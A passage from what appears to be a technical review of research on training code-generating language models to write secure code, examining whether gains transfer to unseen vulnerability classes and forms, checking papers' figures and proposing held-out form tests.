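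That average combines scenarios with very different room for improvement, since 17 of the 30 were already at 96% or higher and seven began at 0%. Those seven are more informative. After training on the nine SVEN entries, six were still at 0% and one had reached 1.1%. When the training data included the missing classes, five of the seven reached 99% or 100%. So the model could learn to avoid these flaws, but it did not do so when trained only on examples of other flaws.

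Transfer to new languages was better. Another 12 scenarios test path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection in JavaScript, Ruby, Java and Go. SVEN's data cover these four classes, but only in Python. The average rose from 33% to 63%, but the gains were uneven. For path traversal, the figure rose from 0% to 100% in JavaScript and stayed at 0% in Ruby and Java.

Adding training data for a class could also make a model worse at tasks in that class. In one scenario for CWE-327, the use of broken or risky cryptography, the model has to write a function that hashes a password. StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 97% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning, 93% after training on SVEN's data, and 3% after training on the full set, which added 23 Python pairs for CWE-327. One possible explanation is that many of those repairs replace an old hash function such as MD5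 with a newer general-purpose one such as SHA-256. That repair works for checking a certificate, but SHA-256 is too fast to protect stored passwords. The model may have learned to use general-purpose hash functions for passwords too.

### When a new CWE number is not a new flaw

Most of these experiments define an unseen class by its CWE number. SecureVibe (2026), for example, counts a CWE entry as unseen if its exact number is absent from the training data, so an unseen entry can be closely related to one in the training data.

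The SVEN scenarios that Huang and colleagues reused hold out a class that overlaps with trained ones. CWE-119, one of the four held-out entries, covers operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer. It is the parent of out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and writes (CWE-787), which are both in the training data. One held-out task is to return the value in an array at an index chosen by the user, which is almost the same as the test task for CWE-125. Another held-out task copies a string into a buffer, and a test for CWE-787 copies one block of memory into another. In each case the repair is to check an index or a length before using it.

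One of the CWE-20 tasks also seems to resemble a trained class, cross-site scripting, because it builds a response that includes user-supplied text. The deserialisation and file permission tasks are further from the training data. Huang and colleagues found that their method, DeepGuard, kept a high proportion of working programs secure on these scenarios for all five models they tried, while SVEN dropped further on some of them. Some of that success may come from tasks that have new CWE numbers but resemble the trained classes.

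When held-out classes resemble the training classes, a gain on them is weaker evidence of generalisation, and a lack of gain is stronger evidence against it. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) sorts CWE entries into groups by hand, and its injection group contains five of SafeCoder's ten unseen entries. One is XPath injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a query on an XML document. It closely resembles SQL injection, for which SafeCoder's training data include 67 newly collected pairs as well as SVEN's. Even with such similar classes in training, three of the four models improved by about a point or less overall. The published averages do not show whether a gain on the injection scenarios offset a loss on the others.

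Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, trained models on C and C++ functions from 110 CWE entries and tested them on 40 that they call previously unseen. Elsewhere they describe the same 40 as the full set in CodeQL's standard benchmark, a fixed list that could overlap with the training data. The functions come from DiverseVul, a dataset that covers 150 entries, so the researchers may well have split it into 110 for training and 40 for testing, with no overlap. But the paper lists neither set, so readers cannot confirm this. Even if no entry is in both sets, similar memory errors probably are, because C and C++ programs have so many closely related ones.

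Wang and colleagues designed their split to avoid this problem. One group has 27 CWE entries for injection, which involves untrusted data reaching an interpreter, a parser or another component. The other has 15 entries for memory safety, which they define broadly to include integer overflow, infinite loops and excessive memory allocation. To train on one group, they used only problems whose CWE labels all fell inside it.

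The groups are not perfectly separate. The injection group includes CWE-676, the use of potentially dangerous functions, such as a C function that copies a string without checking its length. This probably made little difference, since all the training problems were in Python, where such functions are rarely used. The test still compares flaws with different causes and repairs, which a split by CWE number cannot guarantee.

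### Steering the model while it writes

A high score on held-out classes is evidence about security training only if the training produced it. DeepGuard also intervenes while the model generates code, which makes its results harder to attribute to training.

During training, DeepGuard combines the internal representations from the model's last four layers and passes them to a small network called the security analyser. One part of the loss rewards the analyser for scoring a secure program above its vulnerable counterpart, and other parts keep the model fluent and close to its original behaviour. DeepGuard also keeps a tally for every token in the vocabulary, which goes up when the token appears in a secure program and down when it appears in a vulnerable one.

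When the model receives a prompt, the analyser gives it a security score s between 0 and 1. DeepGuard then changes the model's raw score z for each possible next token:

z′ = z + (1 − s) · T / max|T|

Here T is the token's tally, and max|T| is the largest absolute tally of any token. The adjustment is stronger for prompts that look less secure and stays fixed throughout the program. In a command-injection task, it made the token that opens an f-string less likely and `subprocess` more likely. Those tokens often distinguish vulnerable programs from secure ones, but an f-string is harmless in most code.

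Huang and colleagues measured the effect of DeepGuard's adjustment while Seed-Coder-8B writes code, testing on the vulnerability classes used in training. The secure-and-functional rate was 61.8% for the original model and 80.7% with DeepGuard. With the trained weights but no adjustment it was 61.5%, so nearly all of the gain for this model came from the adjustment. Prompting the original model to write secure code, with no training, gave 74.5%. The adjustment also lowered the trained model's pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of general programming tasks, from 79.6% to 72.1%.

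The same pattern may not hold for the held-out scenarios or the other four models. If it does, DeepGuard's scores are evidence that a tally of tokens from nine vulnerability classes is useful in four others, but not that the model's weights have learned to avoid unseen flaws.

This issue is simpler for methods that don't train the code model. PromSec rewrites the prompt, and RESCUE retrieves security information to add to it. Researchers can hide some CWE entries from the part of the system that prepares the prompt and then test the model on those entries. A good result would show only that the added text helped with a new class.

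### A language model as judge

Chen and colleagues call their method Tree-like Self-Play. It starts with a secure function and uses a language model to mark the lines where a programmer could easily have introduced a flaw. For example, a call to `strncpy`, which limits how many characters it copies, could have been a call to `strcpy`, which does not. An earlier copy of the model being trained then writes its own continuation from each marked point. Training makes the original function y more probable relative to the continuation y′ by minimising:

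log(1 + exp(f(y′) − f(y))), where f(y) = λ · log(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

P_new is the probability under the model being trained, P_old is the probability under the earlier copy, and λ sets the strength of the preference. The published algorithm treats every continuation as the worse version, even if it is secure. Like SafeCoder, the method focuses on the places where secure and insecure programs differ.

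On the 40 test entries, the number of vulnerabilities in 150 programs fell for all three models:

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning on secure code | After Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 32 |

The paper's abstract gives a 24.5% reduction, which is about the average of the three models' reductions from their starting points (47%, 13% and 14%). Its introduction gives 32%, which matches the difference between the second and third columns for CodeLlama.

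Only CodeLlama's improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain. The number of programs with at least one vulnerability fell from 51 to 27 for CodeLlama, and from 26 to 21 and 29 to 27 for the two Qwen models. If each model's two sets of 150 programs were independent, the drop of five would have a standard error of about six. The sets share their prompts, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would need results for individual programs.

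A language model judged the finished programs, because compiling so many C and C++ programs for analysis was impractical. Chen and colleagues checked the model that marked risky lines against human experts and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.86. That agreement does not measure the recall or precision of the model that judged the finished programs. Both could change with the form of the code, as they can for a rule-based checker.

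The test also did not run the programs to see if they worked, which matters for the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval pass rate from 52% to 73% and nearly doubled its vulnerabilities, while Tree-like Self-Play raised the pass rate only to 55%. A model that completes more of its task writes more code that can contain a flaw, so part of the difference in vulnerabilities may reflect how much working code each model produced.

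The paper also describes some of its counts in two different ways. For CodeLlama, it reports 115 vulnerabilities before training and 94 afterwards, once for a test in C and C++ and again for a test of transfer to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. One of the descriptions may be wrong, which makes the claim of transfer between languages hard to assess.

The results by CWE entry suggest a limit to what the method teaches. Compared with self-play that does not mark risky lines, Tree-like Self-Play left fewer cases of unchecked return values and cross-site scripting, but more cases of null pointer dereference and use after free. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the distance between a mistake and its effect, which is usually short for the first two flaws but can span many harmless lines for the other two.

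### Training on security reasoning

SecPI trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Wang and colleagues selected 1,327 Python problems that a language model had flagged as possibly leading to a security flaw. They prompted a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, to list the CWE entries that might apply to each problem, write working code, and then revise the code to remove any of those flaws. They fine-tuned the target model on the resulting reasoning and code but left out the security prompt, so the target model learned to do the security review without being asked.

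In one example of the intended effect, the task was to write a C function that returns a welcome message for a web page. The original QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, inserted the user's name unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting (CWE-79). After training, the model's reasoning began with the size of the memory buffer, then returned to the task description, noted that a browser would display the message as HTML, and named CWE-79. Its code replaced the five characters that have a special meaning in HTML.

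Wang and colleagues tested transfer between their injection and memory-safety groups with QwQ 32B on CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to check both its function and its security. The printed results contain an error. For training on injection and testing on memory safety, the paper gives a secure-and-functional rate of 73.3% and says that 51.3% of working programs were secure. This is impossible, because:

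secure-and-functional rate = share that work × secure share of working programs

The rate on the left cannot be higher than the secure share on the right. Exchanging the two percentages and leaving the reported gains where they are gives these results:

| Trained on | Tested on | Secure-and-functional rate | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 42.4% → 51.3% | 47.3% → 73.3% |
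| Memory safety | Injection | 44.0% → 68.8% | 50.0% → 89.3% |

This reading implies that 88% to 90% of programs worked before training, close to the 84% implied by the original model's results on the whole benchmark. If the gains belonged with the other percentages too, only 39% to 46% would have worked, so exchanging only the percentages is the more likely correction. The abstract gives the gain on memory safety as 9.9 points, but the results table gives 8.9. The appendix lists the CWE entries in each group but no scores that would settle the difference. Other figures also vary by a point within the paper, so this is probably an error, and it has little effect on the conclusion.

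In the corrected figures, training QwQ on injection also lowered the share of memory-safety programs that worked from about 90% to 70%. The share that worked but were insecure fell by about 29 points, but the share that were both secure and working rose by only 9, while the share that did not work rose by 20. Training on memory safety and testing on injection gave a better result, with 25 points more secure, working programs and 11 points more broken ones. The secure-and-functional rate therefore still supports the claim of transfer, but the gain on memory safety is much smaller than the 26-point rise in the secure share suggests.

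This is stronger evidence of transfer than the other experiments provide, because the two groups have different causes, the results come from running the code, and the gain appears in both directions. However, the experiment covers one model, with five programs per task and no published error bars. Its description also omits the number of tasks in each group, so the uncertainty in a 9-point gain is hard to estimate.

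The training text may also have mentioned the held-out classes. Wang and colleagues removed problems labelled with those classes, but they do not describe removing mentions of them from the reasoning. They instructed DeepSeek R1 to list possible CWE entries, and the paper's example of this reasoning includes one entry judged relevant and another judged probably not applicable. The reasoning for an injection problem could therefore mention a buffer overflow, even if the final code had nothing to do with one.

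### Whether reasoning explains the transfer

SafeCoder trained on the tokens that distinguish a secure program from a vulnerable one, while SecPI trained on a written search for possible flaws. Such a search could apply to any vulnerability class, which might explain why SecPI transferred and SafeCoder did not.

Several of Wang and colleagues' other experiments support that explanation. They repeated the training with problems that a language model had classified as unrelated to security, while asking DeepSeek R1 to review its code for flaws as before. Across all of CWEval, the secure share of working programs rose by 26 points, compared with about 30 for the security-related problems, and the secure-and-functional rate rose by 8 points instead of 14. The training data contained few, if any, real examples of the flaws in the test, so most of the rise in the secure share must have come from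 learning to check for flaws. The same procedure with short competition problems raised the secure share by only 7.5 points and slightly lowered the secure-and-functional rate.

The untrained QwQ did best with a prompt that named the CWE entries to avoid. But when DeepSeek R1 was given that kind of prompt to write the training examples, QwQ learned less from them than from examples written with the usual prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek R1 treating the listed entries as requirements, so its reasoning never showed QwQ how to discover them.

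A habit of looking for flaws only helps a model that already knows something about them. Before SecPI training, QwQ's secure-and-functional rate on CWEval was 48.2% with an ordinary prompt and 60.7% with SecPI's security prompt. After training, it was 62.2% with the ordinary prompt. The security prompt alone therefore raised the rate by 12.5 points, compared with 14 for training. This suggests that training on injection problems probably led QwQ to use what it had already learned about memory safety in earlier training, and taught it little new about the subject.

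That kind of transfer is still useful to someone who wants safer code without writing a security prompt each time. But it depends on the model, and the models in the SafeCoder experiments had much less knowledge to draw on. When He et al. gave four instruction-tuned models of that period a general request for secure code, the share of secure programs rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Naming the exact flaw to avoid raised it by 3 to 8 points. If those models knew little about the unseen vulnerability classes, training them to reason about security might not have helped either.

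The tests of SafeCoder and SecPI differ in more than the training method. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, while the models in SafeCoder's held-out test had between one and seven billion. SafeCoder's test used CodeQL to check the code, SecPI's ran the programs, and the two held out different classes. Wang and colleagues compared SecPI with PurpCode, another model trained to reason about security, but the two started from different base models and PurpCode used far more training data.

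A direct test would train two copies of QwQ on the same injection problems, one with DeepSeek R1's reasoning and code and the other with the code alone. Both copies, and an untrained copy given SecPI's security prompt, would then write programs for the memory-safety tasks. If only the copy trained on reasoning improved, that would support the explanation. If both trained copies improved equally, the reasoning would not be the cause, and the model's size or earlier training would be a more likely one.

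## Experiments that change the form and keep the flaw

SafeCoder's models improved by 25 points on trained classes, but the training pairs and the test scenarios were both chosen partly with CodeQL, so they may contain the same few surface forms. Testing the models on forms left out of training would show whether they learned to avoid a whole vulnerability class or only the forms in the training pairs.

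### How to run a held-out form test

For SQL injection in Python, the test would have five steps:

1. List the forms of the flaw. For the customer lookup, they include concatenation, `%`, `.format`, f-strings, `.replace` and joining a list of strings. A parameterised query repairs all of these. A column name chosen by the visitor needs a different repair, so it belongs in a separate test.
2. Split the list. For example, train on concatenation and `%`, and hold out f-strings and joined lists.
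3. Write tasks that naturally lead a model to each form.
4. Run the oracle on hand-written programs in every form, some insecure and some secure, to confirm that it can tell them apart.
5. Sort the model's programs by form as well as by security, and count each group before and after training.

Training data usually have a CWE label but no label for the form, so the experimenter has to search the training programs for queries built in the held-out forms and remove those pairs. Harmless uses, such as an f-string in a log message, should stay, because if every f-string disappeared from the security data, the trained model might use fewer of them for reasons unrelated to security.

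A model that starts from an empty file will write whichever form it usually uses, but a half-finished file can steer it towards another. If the file already contains insecure queries built with f-strings, matching the existing code conflicts with writing secure code. If the f-strings appear only in log messages and page titles, the file shows the syntax without the flaw. A model could pass the second kind of task and fail the first because it matches existing code even when that code is insecure.

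Experimenters should try each task on the model before security training and keep those where it often writes the intended insecure form, since the others leave little to improve. They should then generate new programs for the baseline, because tasks chosen for a high insecure rate will tend to show a lower rate the second time even if the model hasn't changed.

Step 4 guards against a checker that detects none of the flaws in the held-out forms. For SQL injection, attacking the running program avoids much of this problem, because the same input works whether the query is built by concatenation or with an f-string.

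Step 5 needs a separate count for programs that contain neither the insecure form nor a proper defence. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) describes a test in which models repaired insecure code, and a repair succeeded only if the insecure pattern was gone and the expected secure pattern was present. In 16% of repairs, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one, for example by deleting a call to the weak hash function MD5 and storing the password as plain text. Some of these programs may be secure because they use a defence that the search pattern did not cover. Even so, the absence of a known insecure pattern is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

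Training two more copies of the model would make the result easier to interpret. Training one on all the forms would show whether the model can learn to avoid the held-out forms from that amount of data. The other would reverse the split, training on the held-out forms and testing on the original training forms. If training on f-strings protected against concatenation but not vice versa, the result would depend on which forms the experimenter chose to train on.

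### What the results could look like

Suppose three models that learned different things each write 100 programs for tasks where concatenation is a natural choice and 100 for tasks where f-strings are. The training data includes concatenation but not f-strings. The table gives invented results for each model. A program counts as "secure" only if it also works.

| | Concatenation tasks: concatenated | Concatenation tasks: f-string | Concatenation tasks: secure | F-string tasks: concatenated | F-string tasks: f-string | F-string tasks: secure |
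|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| Avoids the whole class | 4 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Avoids only the trained form | 4 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Shifts to the held-out form | 4 | 60 | 36 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

The model that avoids only the trained form has learned to replace concatenation with a parameterised query, but it does not treat an f-string as the same mistake. The model that shifts has learned only that concatenation is wrong, so it writes an f-string instead. Their results on the f-string tasks are almost the same, so an experiment needs the concatenation tasks to distinguish them. It also needs the f-string tasks to distinguish the model that avoids only the trained form from the one that generalises, because those two perform similarly on the concatenation tasks.

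The total number of insecure programs falls from 130 out of 200 to 9, 69 and 129 respectively. A checker that recognised only concatenation would report a fall from 65 to 4 for all three.

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. A model might avoid `.format`, which looks a little like `%`, and still write joined lists, so experimenters should report each held-out form separately. They should also count programs that don't work.

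### The closest experiments on code generators

No study seems to have trained a code generator on some forms of a vulnerability class and tested it on equivalent held-out forms, at least among preprints posted since 2025.

*SecureForge* (2026) comes closest to changing the form while keeping the flaw. It covers 25 CWE entries and generates its test scenarios from seed examples that were not used to develop the method. The test has ten scenarios per entry and ten programs per scenario, or 2,500 programs in all. The test examples in each class differ from the development examples, but they can still share the same form. For example, a login page and a product search can both build a query by concatenating strings. SecureForge also optimises the prompt without changing the model's weights, and it scores the main test with a static analyzer.

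Other experiments change the tasks without controlling the form. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that its security training improved results on two further benchmarks, BaxBench and SusVibes. This is evidence of transfer to new tasks, but the flaws may take the same forms in those tasks as in the old ones. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) instead holds out whole classes of flaw and tests on 12 scenarios from the same four CWE entries that DeepGuard's test uses.

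### A retest with changed prompts

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested whether three published methods still work when the wording of the prompt changes. SVEN learns two sets of vectors, either of which can be put in front of the prompt. One steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. They tested SafeCoder using its released version of CodeLlama-7B. PromSec repeatedly repairs the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo and turns each repair into a better prompt, without training the code model.

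The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the comments and descriptions around each task but kept the task and its tests the same. Some rewrites turned instructions into a beginner's informal questions. Others reversed security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". For SVEN and SafeCoder, they also removed all comments but one, or made the remaining comment a short question. For PromSec, they added reassuring comments, hints to write insecure code, example inputs and outputs, or code that never runs.

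The changes had moderate effects on each method's original test. With a 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, SVEN's share of secure programs fell from 93.7% to about 81% with reversed advice and about 85% with beginner's questions. SafeCoder's share fell from 89.0% to 80.6% and 86.3%, respectively. Removing most of the comments lowered SafeCoder's share by about 2 points. PromSec's score rose under every change, from 88% to between 90% and 98%.

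Tessa and colleagues suggest harder inputs made PromSec run more rounds of repair. They also doubt the improvement is real, because only Bandit scored it and nothing checked whether the repaired programs worked.

Reversed advice alone is a poor test of generalisation, because a model that disables validation when told to is following an instruction. But with SVEN's vulnerable vectors, reversed advice raised the share of secure code from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the model had only been obeying the request for insecure code, this share should have fallen. The new wording seems to have weakened the influence of both sets of vectors, which suggests that SVEN's effect depends partly on prompts like those it was trained with.

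#### Scoring security and function together

The researchers then tested all three methods on one benchmark, CodeSecEval, whose Python tasks come with unit tests for functionality and security. They used 67 completion tasks, with ten programs per task. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o each checked whether a program was secure, and the unit tests checked whether it was secure and working. A "consensus" score was meant to count only programs that passed all four. The percentages in the table are shares of the expected number of programs, so an empty response counts as a failure.

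| Method | Prompts | Wrote a program | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o | Unit tests | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Unchanged | 79.4 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| SVEN | Reversed advice | 63.0 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| SVEN | Beginner's questions | 55.5 | 49.6 | 41.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| SafeCoder | Unchanged | 73.4 | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| SafeCoder | Reversed advice | 77.8 | 71.8 | 57.3 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
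| SafeCoder | Beginner's questions | 45.7 | 37.3 | 36.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| PromSec | Unchanged | 100 | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| PromSec | Reversed advice | 100 | 99.4 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 3.1 | 17.6 |
| PromSec | Beginner's questions | 100 | 99.6 | 72.1 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 15.2 |

The most quoted comparison uses unchanged prompts. CodeQL rated 66.3% of SVEN's expected programs secure, but the consensus score was 7.0%. For PromSec, the figures were 98.5% and 15.5%. For SafeCoder, the paper compares a consensus score of 10.2% with a CodeQL figure of 54.6%, but its own results list 54.6% for Bandit and 64.8% for CodeQL. The abstract's range of 3% to 17% covers the consensus scores with reversed advice and beginner's questions. The abstract also claims that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times, based on a comparison of CodeQL with the unit tests on unchanged prompts.

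The consensus scores cannot be right as described. A program that passes all four checks must pass the unit tests, so the consensus score can't exceed the unit-test score, but it does in every row. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it matches GPT-4o's figure to within 0.1 points each time. The calculation may have left out the unit tests. If the unit-test figures are correct, at most 5.8% of SVEN's programs, 3.0% of SafeCoder's and 13.3% of PromSec's passed all four checks on unchanged prompts. These lower figures widen the gap between the checkers and the stricter test.

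Most of that gap was already present on unchanged prompts, where 46% of SVEN's expected programs, 37% of SafeCoder's and 60% of PromSec's failed to run correctly. The gap is also weak evidence of whether security training damaged the models, because the comparison does not include the same models without the security methods. The models behind SVEN are weak at programming even without it. On HumanEval, the largest CodeGen model solved 18.6% of problems at the first attempt without SVEN and 16.9% with its secure vectors.

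Some failures are also unrelated to security. In one task, PromSec produced code that generated a 2048-bit RSA key, as intended, but wrote it as a script instead of defining the function `create_private_key`, so it failed the unit tests. The secure-and-functional rate should count this as a failure because the user asked for a function, but the program does not contain the flaw the task was designed to test.

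#### Empty responses and broken programs

SafeCoder's CodeQL score fell from 64.8% to 37.3% when the prompts were rewritten as beginner's questions. Tessa and colleagues attribute this to heavy reliance on the phrasing of instructions. Phrasing clearly mattered, but CodeQL flagged about the same share of the expected programs as insecure, 8.7% before the change and 8.4% after. Nearly the whole drop came from SafeCoder writing fewer programs, as the share of expected programs it wrote fell by 28 points. Of the programs it did write, CodeQL rated 88% secure with the original prompts and 82% with the beginner's questions.

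PromSec looked like the most robust method on its original test. Its CodeQL score rose slightly under both changes, but its unit-test score fell from 13.3% to 3.1% and 4.8%, the largest drop of the three methods. The share of its programs that did not run correctly rose from 60% to 71% and 76%.

These results show that changing the wording can make each method much less useful. We can't tell from them whether the models stopped avoiding certain flaws, because the unit tests count security failures together with ordinary mistakes and the checkers count broken programs as secure.

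### Why a changed prompt is not a changed form

Surface form is a property of the code the model writes, so a new prompt does not necessarily change it. A formal instruction to look up a customer by name and a beginner's question about the same task could both lead to a concatenated query. If security training stopped the model from concatenating after the formal instruction but not after the question, the model would have failed on a form that was in its training data, because the new wording did not trigger the behaviour it had learned.

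The model could also respond to the new wording by writing an f-string. That would be a failure on a different form, but a score that records only "secure" or "insecure" would be the same. Experimenters would have to sort the programs by form to tell the failures apart, and the retest did not report counts by form. Adding code that never runs has the same limit, since it changes the surrounding code without requiring a new form of the flaw.

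A drop in secure code after rewording might have nothing to do with security training. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from prompts in the LLMSecEval dataset and tested open models from the Qwen, Phi-4 and Athene families on the changed prompts. Both the part removed and its position significantly affected how likely the models were to write insecure code in C, Java and Python. If general-purpose models are this sensitive to wording, a retest needs to give the same changed prompts to the model without its security training. Suppose the share of secure answers falls from 90% to 80% for the trained model and from 60% to 50% for the untrained one. Training still adds 30 points, although the trained model has become less secure.

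An experimenter could separate the effects of prompt wording and the form of the flaw by testing formal and informal prompts, each with files likely to elicit trained forms and files likely to elicit held-out ones. If the model did worse with informal wording on both kinds of form, the trained behaviour would depend on the prompt. If it did worse on held-out forms with either wording, it would have learned to avoid only the forms in its training data.

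### Retrieved examples and "unseen" tests

An earlier paper, *SecCoder* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024), used "generalisation" in yet another sense. Its system adds a secure program to the start of each prompt instead of training the model. It searches a collection of secure programs for the one most similar to the task, measured by the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts.

The SecCoder paper compares SecCoder with SVEN on test cases it calls unseen, which come from nine CWE entries. SVEN was retrained on 723 pairs from which those nine entries had been removed, but SecCoder's collection consisted of 596 secure programs from the same nine entries. The test cases were therefore unseen for SVEN, while SecCoder could look up secure programs of the relevant class.

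SecCoder raised the share of secure programs by an average of 12 points across five models, as measured by CodeQL, and scored 7 points higher than the retrained SVEN. This shows the practical advantage of being able to add examples of a new flaw without retraining. It doesn't show which system would do better on a class of flaw if neither had examples of it.

One published example shows how SecCoder can help. The task is to read a file from a safe folder, where a careless program would allow path traversal. The retrieved program calls `flask.safe_join`, a function that keeps a path inside a given folder, and the model then calls `safe_join` in its code. This is nearly the opposite of a held-out form test, because the model had been shown the secure form it used.

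Copying the right defence cannot explain every gain, though. The retriever had to return about five programs on average before one shared the task's CWE entry, and SecCoder used only the first, so the example often came from a different weakness class. A randomly chosen secure program raised the smallest CodeGen model's share of secure output from 58% to 67%, while the retrieved program raised it to 75%. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, a random program made almost no difference. Any secure example may sometimes lead a model to write more secure code.

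Two later retrieval systems were tested on classes of flaw left out of their own collections, but neither test held out particular forms of a flaw. *RESCUE* (2025) reports an average gain of 3.9 points on CWE entries absent from its knowledge base, and a larger gain on entries it covers. It attributes the gain on absent entries to patterns that different entries often share and to some security advice that applies widely. *SEEK* (2026) uses the links between CWE entries to find advice from related ones. On 23 tasks in 13 entries for which it had no linked example of a repair, 85.2% of programs were secure and working.

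### What detectors learn from the same kind of data

Models trained to detect flaws provide more direct evidence about surface patterns. A detector classifies a given program as vulnerable or not, so the experimenter can choose exactly which programs to give it.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, used this control to test for what they call a "semantic trap", in which a model learns what vulnerable functions tend to look like but not what makes them vulnerable. From three collections of real C and C++ code, they built two datasets with the same vulnerable functions. The safe functions were unrelated code in one dataset and patched versions of the vulnerable functions in the other, often differing from the originals by only a line or two.

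They fine-tuned five models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. Some were trained to give only a verdict, while others were also trained to write out their reasoning, using explanations from a stronger model that had access to the correct answer. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical.

| Safe functions in training | Reasoning | Safe functions in the test | Recall | False-positive rate |
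|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | Unrelated | 84.97% | 23.67% |
| Unrelated | No | Patched | 96.98% | 94.38% |
| Unrelated | Yes | Patched | 69.41% | 64.60% |
| Patched | No | Patched | 77.65% | 67.62% |

The detector trained with unrelated functions as its non-vulnerable examples seemed to work well until the test included patched code. It then flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions, but also 94% of the repaired ones. Its accuracy on this test was 58%, while calling every function vulnerable would have scored about 57%. The detector had learned features that separate vulnerable functions from unrelated code, but these features mostly remain after the repair.

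Reasoning reduced the false-positive rate to 65%, which Huang, Sun and colleagues treat as a significant improvement. But recall fell almost as far, to 69%. The gap between the two rates grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 points, so the model mainly became less likely to label any code vulnerable. Training on patched pairs without reasoning did better, but its gap of 10 points is still poor.

Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so a detector should find about the same share of them in either test, but recall was 85% in one and 97% in the other. The researchers may have split the two datasets into training and test sets separately, in which case many vulnerable functions in the patched test could have been in the detector's training data. Some of the false alarms would then occur because the detector had memorised the vulnerable original. It would still have failed to notice the repair,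 but that failure would be less general than learning a misleading pattern.

The researchers also tested the detectors on code edited to look different but behave the same. They made seven kinds of edit, including renaming functions and parameters, inserting comments or line breaks, and adding code that never runs. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for detectors trained without reasoning and by at most 1.1 points for those trained with it. These edits mostly leave the dangerous operation unchanged. Rewriting that operation while keeping the flaw, for example by turning a concatenated query into an f-string, would be a more demanding test.

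Larger repairs were easier to recognise. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the F1 score rose from 50% on the most similar pairs to 63% on the least similar. But the correlation for individual pairs was very weak, with an absolute value between 0.03 and 0.07 across the five models, and people also find small repairs hard to notice. This evidence therefore adds little to the case for a semantic trap.

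#### Detectors on independent data

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors perform outside the dataset they were trained on. Its benchmark, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable and 50 repaired functions for each of the 25 CWE entries that MITRE ranks as most dangerous, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows results for UniXcoder, a small model for code.

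| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 |
| SafeCoder's pairs | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 |

The detector trained on BigVul did little better than guessing on new data. But BigVul has unusually poor labels. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues found that in 94% of its pairs the "vulnerable" and "fixed" functions were identical apart from spacing. A model can't learn the cause of a flaw from two copies of the same code, so the detector had to learn something else that predicted the label.

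Training on TitanVul, which the same researchers built by filtering seven public datasets with language models, gave the reverse result, with higher accuracy on BenchVul than on TitanVul's own test data. Adding synthetic examples to the training data raised accuracy on BenchVul further, to 0.874. Part of that gain may come from learning the generator's style, because the same method produced some of BenchVul's examples for CWE entries with too few real ones.

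The result for SafeCoder's pairs is the most relevant to security training, because SafeCoder's models were trained on the same pairs. A detector trained on them kept its accuracy on new data from BenchVul, so the pairs contain information that carries over to other programs. However, BenchVul does not sort its functions by form, and it draws on the same public collections as the training sets, with duplicates removed. The detector's training data may therefore have already included most of the common forms.

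#### From detection to generation

Poor results from detectors do not imply that security training fails on held-out forms. A detector has to recognise every insecure form it meets, but a generator can rely on one secure form, such as the parameterised query.

Good detection would not be enough either, because the gains from SecPI's security prompt suggest that a model can have learned about a flaw and still write it when the prompt doesn't ask for secure code. Writing code also involves demands that detecting flaws does not, such as matching the surrounding file's style and finishing the task.

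Detectors are also trained differently from SafeCoder. A detector learns from one label for a whole function, so it can use anything that predicts the label, including the function's length or subject. SafeCoder's masks rule out shortcuts based on the unchanged code. SafeCoder's training is therefore closer to the patched pairs in the experiment by Huang, Sun and colleagues, which gave somewhat better discrimination than unrelated code.

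The detector experiments show that models can score well on data like their training data by relying on patterns that remain after the vulnerability is fixed. They don't estimate how often code generators do the same. To investigate the connection, researchers running a held-out form test could show the trained generator the hand-written programs from step 4 and ask which are vulnerable. If it identified an injection in an f-string but kept writing such f-strings itself, the training would have left a gap between its ability to detect the flaw and its ability to avoid it when writing code. If it labelled the f-string safe, more varied training examples would be the more obvious remedy.

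## Audits of the checkers themselves

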